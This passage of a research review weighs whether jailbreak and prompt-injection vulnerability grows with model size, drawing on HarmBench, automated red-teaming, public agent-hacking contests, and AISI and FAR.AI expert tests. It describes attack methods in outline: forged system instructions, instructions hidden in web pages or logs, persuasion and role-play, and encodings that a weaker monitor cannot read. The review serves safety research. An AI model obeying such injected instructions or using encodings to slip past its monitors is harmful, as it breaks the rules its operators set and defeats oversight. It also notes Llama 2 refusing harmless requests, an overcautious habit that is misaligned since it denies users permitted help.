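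The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker had the advantage against any given model. But the lines for larger models tended to lie higher, as if c had risen. A developer may therefore gain more by moving to a larger model than by continuing to train the same one. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

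This forecast has limitations. D includes only adversarial training, and pretraining a larger model takes far more compute. The attacker's compute also rises with model size even if the attack takes no more steps, because every step runs the target model. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. The slope describes only one kind of attack and one defence, and it might change with a form of adversarial training that needs less compute.

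### Stable within families, different between them

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of chatbots that refuse dangerous requests. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using a new collection of 510 harmful behaviours. Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness, but robustness differed greatly between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

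GCG, for instance, succeeded 31.8% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% on the 13-billion one. Mazeika and colleagues then adversarially trained a version of Mistral 7B, on which GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time. The trained model was less resistant to attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It also scored lower on a conversation test than a comparable Mistral model, 6.0 against 6.5.

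Copyright requests were the only ones that showed a trend with model size. The largest models reproduced protected text more often, probably because smaller models hadn't memorized it. For other requests, an answer counted as a success if it was a clear attempt to help, even a poor one, so the score depended little on the model's ability.

*HarmBench* reported little about models below 7 billion parameters, where a size trend is easiest to find. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compares plain harmful requests with the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The last column gives the rise in the log odds of success.

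| Model | Plain requests | With a jailbreak template | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |

The templates gave attackers a fairly similar boost at every model size. Large models did better mainly because attackers started with lower odds of success against them, as they did against the larger Qwen3-VL models in many-shot attacks. The boost looks slightly greater for small models, but the average difference between small and large models would almost disappear if the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless answers.

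Size was still a poor guide to how vulnerable an individual model was. Of the templates, 25.4% jailbroke Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0% jailbroke Mixtral, which has 47 billion. However, Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters per token and was the oldest model tested. *JailBound* (2026) found that in three model families, a middle-sized model was more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger models.

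### When the attacker is also a model

All of these comparisons treat vulnerability as a property of the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the attacker too. The researchers had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play, persuasion and gradual escalation over a conversation. A pairing's score was the share of 50 harmful requests on which the best of the four methods succeeded, with up to 25 tries per request.

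Safety-trained models tend to refuse to help with jailbreaks, so the researchers first undid this training in the 22 models they used as attackers by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacking model's capability. More capable models were also harder to attack. Success fell gradually as the target's exam score approached that of the strongest attacker (about 62%), then sharply once the target scored higher. An attacker's scores in social sciences, such as psychology, predicted its success better than its science and engineering scores did. The researchers suspect this is because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, though a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

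Four target models, Llama 2 at all three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, although later Llama models were not. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the four models' extra robustness to unusually heavy safety training. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests.

The experiment also has some bearing on claim (c), that dependence on instructions makes larger models vulnerable. Every target had the same system prompt, which Meta wrote for Llama 2 to encourage safe answers, so some of its harmlessness depended on following instructions. If that dependence made more capable models more vulnerable, they should have been easier to attack, but they were harder. However, the researchers did not repeat the attacks without the prompt, so it is impossible to tell how much the prompt contributed.

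### Why the same curve gives opposite forecasts

Panfilov and colleagues summarise their results with a capability gap, the difference between the attacker's and the target's exam scores after converting both to log odds:

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)],

where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is ahead. For the typical target, excluding the four unusual Llama models, the log odds of a successful attack are

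1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the log odds are −0.79, which corresponds to a success rate of 31%. The table applies the formula to three situations. Its first column gives the exam score of whichever side is improving.

| Exam score of the improving side | Attacker stays at 80%, target improves | Target stays at 80%, attacker improves | Both improve together |
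|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| 80% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 31% |
| 95% | 3% | 87% | 31% |

The second column describes an attacker whose skill stays the same while developers release better models. Panfilov and colleagues apply this case to human testers, whom they assume to be equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%. By their formula, a human tester would succeed about 30% of the time against a target that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that manual testing will find fewer and fewer weaknesses.

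The third column describes a company that keeps using the same model while better attackers become available. A safety test from a year ago now understates the risk, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

So whether more capable AI makes jailbreaking harder depends on who can use it. Under this formula, an attacker with a model as capable as the target doesn't fall behind. But the formula assumes that a gap of a given size matters equally at every level of ability, and the experiments can't confirm this for attackers that score far above 62%, the highest score among the attackers tested. People also differ from the attacking models because they remember a trick that worked and reuse it on other requests.

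The exam measures ability poorly near the top of its scale. Going from 98% to 99% changes the log odds as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions could noticeably shift a forecast about very capable models. Capable models are also often newer ones that developers put more safety work into, so the curve doesn't prove that ability itself protects them.

### Attacks that worked better on larger models

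One comparison did find that vulnerability rose with model size outside many-shot attacks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, used the *HarmBench* requests to test five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all distilled (trained to imitate a larger model). The table includes GCG and three other attacks: H-CoT, which inserts traces of a model's reasoning into the prompt; PAIR, which has another model rewrite the request repeatedly; and PAP, which uses persuasion.

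| DeepSeek model | Plain request | GCG | H-CoT | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 30.9% | 20.6% |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 33.0% | 18.4% |
| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 36.7% | 19.4% |

GCG and H-CoT improved most as models got larger. GCG did no better than a plain request on the smallest model but beat it by 15 points on the largest. PAIR improved more slowly and never did better than a plain request, while PAP showed no steady trend. Wu and colleagues suggest that adding parameters may make a model's safety behaviour less consistent.

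Weak safety training may also explain the trend. These models gave harmful answers to between 34% and 42% of the plain requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4 Turbo, so their safety training was evidently weak to begin with. Howe and colleagues had already found that, without safety training, larger size doesn't reliably protect a model. The trend is also less regular than the endpoints suggest, since GCG did worse on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the two models just below it in size.

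At all five model sizes, the study also reports identical success rates for two different attacks, which are listed under separate headings. At least one set of figures is probably a copying mistake. This doesn't affect the attacks in the table, but it is a reason to want a replication.

The PAIR results don't fit the capability-gap curve well, since the curve predicts that a given attacker will do worse against more capable targets. Differences in safety training could explain the mismatch. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target a safety prompt, which more capable models may follow better, but nobody has tested whether the prompt explains the mismatch.

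### How the judge can change the ranking

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received 250 prompts, which included plain requests, role-play, hypothetical scenarios, commands to ignore the rules, and disguised text. A simple program scored the answers by searching for phrases typical of refusals, and a language model scored them by assessing their content.

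| Model | Success rate, phrase-matching judge | Success rate, content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable model according to the phrase-matching judge and the second safest according to the content judge. Most of the discrepancy arose because the phrase-matching judge recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 8B often wrote curly ones. The judge therefore counted 49 of the model's refusals as successful attacks, which added almost 20 percentage points to the model's score.

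The content judge isn't a reliable standard either. It read only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it counted answers with partial or heavily qualified information as successes. If only clearly harmful answers count, Mistral 7B's rate falls from 62.0% to 8.8%. The judge, Phi-4 14B, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman call their results provisional, partly because an early human check found much less harm than the judge had.

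They report that size did not significantly predict robustness. The correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64 (p = 0.12), so if anything, larger models were safer. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because with seven models a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

### What varies along with size

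Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways that affect how easily attacks succeed. Developers seldom disclose how much effort they put into safety training, so Panfilov and colleagues had to use exam scores as a stand-in. Training data can also obscure the effect of size. Howe and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 models differed less from each other than the Pythia models did partly because larger models had written much of Qwen2.5's training text.

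Researchers can also run small and large models differently. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, the small models ran in compressed form on a local machine, while commercial services hosted the large ones with their own settings. The judge also agreed less with a human reviewer on the models that were jailbroken most often. The gap between small and large models remained after a harsh correction for incoherent answers, but Phi-3.5-mini's apparent lead over models of similar size depended on how the judge scored those answers.

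Success rates from different studies are even harder to combine. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length can change the rate by up to 30% when a program judges success by looking for refusal phrases. The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in earlier comparisons, by sending plain requests 50 times each with very random sampling. Some of those requests were barely harmful, so that figure isn't comparable with *HarmBench*'s either.

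Chance affects the results more than most comparisons allow for. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 75 base models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three base models for each set differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Each base model went through safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

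The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse. Differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that around half of the variation was due to chance. When two models were pretrained on the same data in different runs, the same jailbreak template worked best on both in only 27% of cases.

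Developers normally release one model of each size, so differences in a comparison of three sizes may come from chance in the three pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues found the same dependence on the pretraining run when they repeated the experiment at 150 and 300 million parameters with one of the 25 sets of data. At all three sizes, models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with correlations of at least 0.98. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlations were lower, between 0.77 and 0.81. All three sizes are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how much chance matters in the models that developers release.

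## Tests of deployed systems by human attackers

Most comparisons of many models use fixed or automated attacks. Human attackers can invent a new trick, work out why it failed and reuse what they learned on the next model. They have also attacked commercial systems whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. The results of these human attacks give little support to claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size. More capable systems have been slightly harder to attack on average, but the differences between developers are much larger.

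### Crowdworkers against models of three sizes

The earliest large experiment found that one type of model became harder to attack as it got larger. Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make its models behave badly, a practice known as red teaming (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

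Each attack was an open-ended conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers didn't know which of four types of model they were attacking:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, to make it act as a chatbot.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
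- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful.
- The RLHF model had learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

Anthropic trained the preference model on the workers' choices and used it to score the attacks, giving each conversation the score of its most harmful reply. By this measure, RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, mostly because they were evasive, but the RLHF model matched them at 52 billion parameters.

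This result is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise the same kind of score, and the larger ones may partly have become better at earning it. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but those ratings were noisy, which could hide a small trend. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

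The prompted model is relevant to claim (c), that dependence on instructions causes the vulnerability, because its harmlessness came from example conversations showing good behaviour in its prompt, not from preference training. In earlier tests with fixed questions, the same prompt had made models less toxic, especially the largest. Against human attackers, it made almost no difference at any size. So harmlessness that came from a prompt was fragile here, but claim (c) also requires it to become more fragile as models grow, and it didn't. This evidence is only indirect because the prompt contained no explicit safety instruction.

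The crowdworkers also missed an important weakness in the RLHF model. Anthropic's staff found informally that it would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. This attack, which exploits the model's willingness to do what the user asks, doesn't appear in the published data. The trend with model size might have looked different if the crowdworkers had used it often.

### A contest to break AI agents

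In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a much larger test, a public contest sponsored by AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The models worked as agents, which means they could use tools. The tools, such as a patient database or an online shop, were all simulated.

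Each of the 44 scenarios gave the attackers a specific goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and its system prompt forbade it to reveal one patient's records to another. In another, a pharmaceutical sales agent was required to keep the price of insulin at or below $35 a vial, and the attackers had to get it to sell 1,250 vials for at least $350 each. Without the rules in its prompt, a model might have no reason to refuse to look up a record. The contest therefore tested harmlessness that depends on following instructions more directly than most jailbreak studies do.

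Attackers could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file (indirect prompt injection). The table shows the share of user sessions in which attackers succeeded.

| Type of violation | Direct attack | Indirect attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | none reported | 7.0% |
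| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The agents often obeyed commands in text they were only meant to process. The Inverse Scaling Prize had tested for the same weakness in much simpler models.

The categories offer a rough check on claim (c). Prohibited content included malicious code and scams, which developers train models to refuse, whereas confidentiality depended more on the rules in each agent's prompt. Direct attacks succeeded more often at breaching confidentiality (7.8%) than at producing prohibited content (4.8%). But they succeeded least often at making agents take prohibited actions, even though many of those actions were forbidden only by the prompt. The categories differ in too many other ways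 for these results to settle the claim.

One of the most common attacks placed fake system instructions in the attacker's text. Variants of it worked on every model and target behaviour tested. Training a model to prioritise system messages won't help much if the model can't distinguish real ones from forged ones.

Every model eventually failed on every target behaviour. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and reran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Most models failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 tries.

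Size made little consistent difference. The study describes GPT-4.5 as roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o, but their robustness differed by far less than that. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Overall, more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but barely helped o3-mini.

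### A second contest with newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest that was only for indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. This stricter rule, and counting by attempt instead of by session, make the success rates much lower than in the first contest.

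The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were harder to attack, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Of these three, only Haiku had its reasoning mode switched on. Reasoning seemed to help another model, Kimi K2, resist attacks, so the comparison may understate the advantage of the larger Claude models.

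Capability was a poor predictor of how well models from different families resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The attacks that broke Opus therefore exploited weaknesses that the other models shared. If Opus were vulnerable because it was unusually good at following instructions, those attacks should often have failed on less capable models. The sample was small, though, and participants could adapt a trick that had already worked elsewhere.

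### How much capability explains

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used the first contest to measure how closely robustness follows capability. It plotted each model's GPQA score against its resistance to a selection of the contest's attacks. A straight line fitted to the points had an R² of 0.097.

R² compares two ways of predicting each model's robustness. One uses the line, and the other ignores capability and predicts the average for every model:

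R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line) / (sum of squared errors using the average).

R² is the share of the variation in robustness that the line accounts for, from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect prediction). Here it is 0.097, or 9.7%. Suppose models' attack success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Predictions based on their GPQA scores would still typically be off by √(1 − 0.097) × 10, or about 9.5 points.

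The size of the correlation is the square root of R², about 0.31, but R² doesn't show whether more capable models do better or worse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says the slight trend favours more capable models but is small compared with the gains from targeted work on safeguards.

The second contest gave almost the same result. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 (R² = 0.096), but with only 13 models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). If we treat those models as a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. More capable models could therefore be much harder to attack, equally hard or somewhat easier. The result is evidence against their being much easier to attack, although differences in developers' safety work could hide a real effect in either direction.

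### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's own experts attack systems in cooperation with the companies that make them. They have found at least one universal jailbreak for every system tested. The information these jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards, which fits the finding that capable models keep most of their ability after a jailbreak.

AISI compared two systems released six months apart and recorded a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to jailbreak them for biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

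The later system may well have been more capable, and research on automated attackers predicts that attackers of fixed skill will struggle more against more capable models. But AISI attributes the progress to added layers of defence, such as deliberative alignment, monitors that check conversations in real time, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

Davies gives a comparison that supports this explanation. On a single model, the experts needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's size and general capability can't explain this thirtyfold difference, because they were the same in both cases. The developer had put much more work into blocking requests related to biological misuse. The time needed to find a jailbreak also varied widely across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

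Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on the experts' skill, luck and which attacks are already known. The experts have also developed better methods as defences improved, so they probably achieved more in an hour in 2025 than in 2023.

Greater capability can still help an attacker if the defences don't improve too. AISI gives the example of a capable model guarded by a weaker monitoring model. The attacker could communicate with the capable model in a language or an encoding that the monitor can't read. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, here between the model and its monitor. A company that upgraded the model but kept the old monitor could make its service easier to attack, even if the new model refused harmful requests as reliably as the old one.

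### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Unlike AISI's comparisons, FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, names the systems it covers. The team gathered 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program put together 1,000 of these at random and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500, so the leaderboard is only partly a test by a human attacker.

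The researchers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks, using 72 requests for each of the five areas. To save money, they first tried every attack on 8 requests per area, and stopped testing it in any area where it worked on fewer than half of them. A jailbreak counted as universal if it eventually worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

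| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience made attacks much more successful. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and about 2%. But the expert mostly improved attacks in areas where the random search had already done well, and found nothing that worked on the two strongest systems.

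The costs assume random search with FAR.AI's own tools. For the two strongest systems, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. A longer search might still find one. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which can be particularly effective against well-defended systems. AISI's experts can adapt their attacks in this way, so a system that held against FAR.AI's test might still fall to a determined human attacker.

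All four systems were their developers' flagship models, so a general effect of capability is unlikely to explain the more than hundredfold difference in costs. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood attack.

The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 suggests that safeguards can improve in one area without improving in general. The expert-designed attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. If greater capability had made the model more robust in general, the improvement should not have been confined to biology.

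Scoring errors probably don't explain the gaps. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the automated judges had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failed ones as successes. Errors of this size could change the counts, but they couldn't produce a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

### Evidence on the models of late 2026

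There is less public evidence about the newest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest on indirect attacks up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest that Reflection and other developers are sponsoring, with large prizes for attacks on commercial agents. These contests could provide useful comparisons between generations of models if the organisers publish results for each model.

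Official tests may become harder to compare over time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described September reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Without those models, AISI could not tell whether the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours has continued at the companies with some of the strongest safeguards.

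F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 High third for security, with a score of 93.31, just behind Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61. This looks very different from FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5. The newer Grok may have much better safeguards, but F5 and FAR.AI use different tests, so we can't tell from their rankings how much it improved.

### What tests of whole systems leave open

A commercial AI service usually includes more than a model. Separate programs called classifiers may screen what users send and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. Suppose a service has one classifier, which checks the model's answers. A harmful answer then reaches the attacker only if the model complies and the classifier misses it:

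attack success rate = C × (1 − F),

where C is the share of attacks with which the model complies, and F is the share of the resulting harmful answers that the classifier blocks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented service | Model complies (C) | Classifier blocks (F) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no classifier | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Large model, strong classifier | 60% | 95% | 3% |
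| Large model, same classifier, attack disguised so that it misses more | 60% | 50% | 30% |

An outside tester would see only the last column, where the large model looks safer in the first two rows although it complies six times as often. The tester would wrongly conclude that harmlessness had improved with size, and could not tell whether the model's own harmlessness depended on instructions, trained refusal or missing knowledge.

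The agent contests probably come closer to testing the models themselves, because the attackers' goals included breaking rules specific to one scenario, such as a price limit on insulin. A general filter for dangerous content would not recognise most of these violations. But the models compared also differed in developer and training, and the contests didn't vary where each rule came from, which a proper test of claim (c) would do.

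Size is also difficult to study in commercial systems because developers rarely disclose parameter counts. Researchers use exam scores as a proxy for size, but a small recent model can outscore a much larger old one. The 2022 experiment is still unusual because it had human attackers, known model sizes and matched types of training. However, its largest model had 52 billion parameters and predates most of the attacks and defences in use today.
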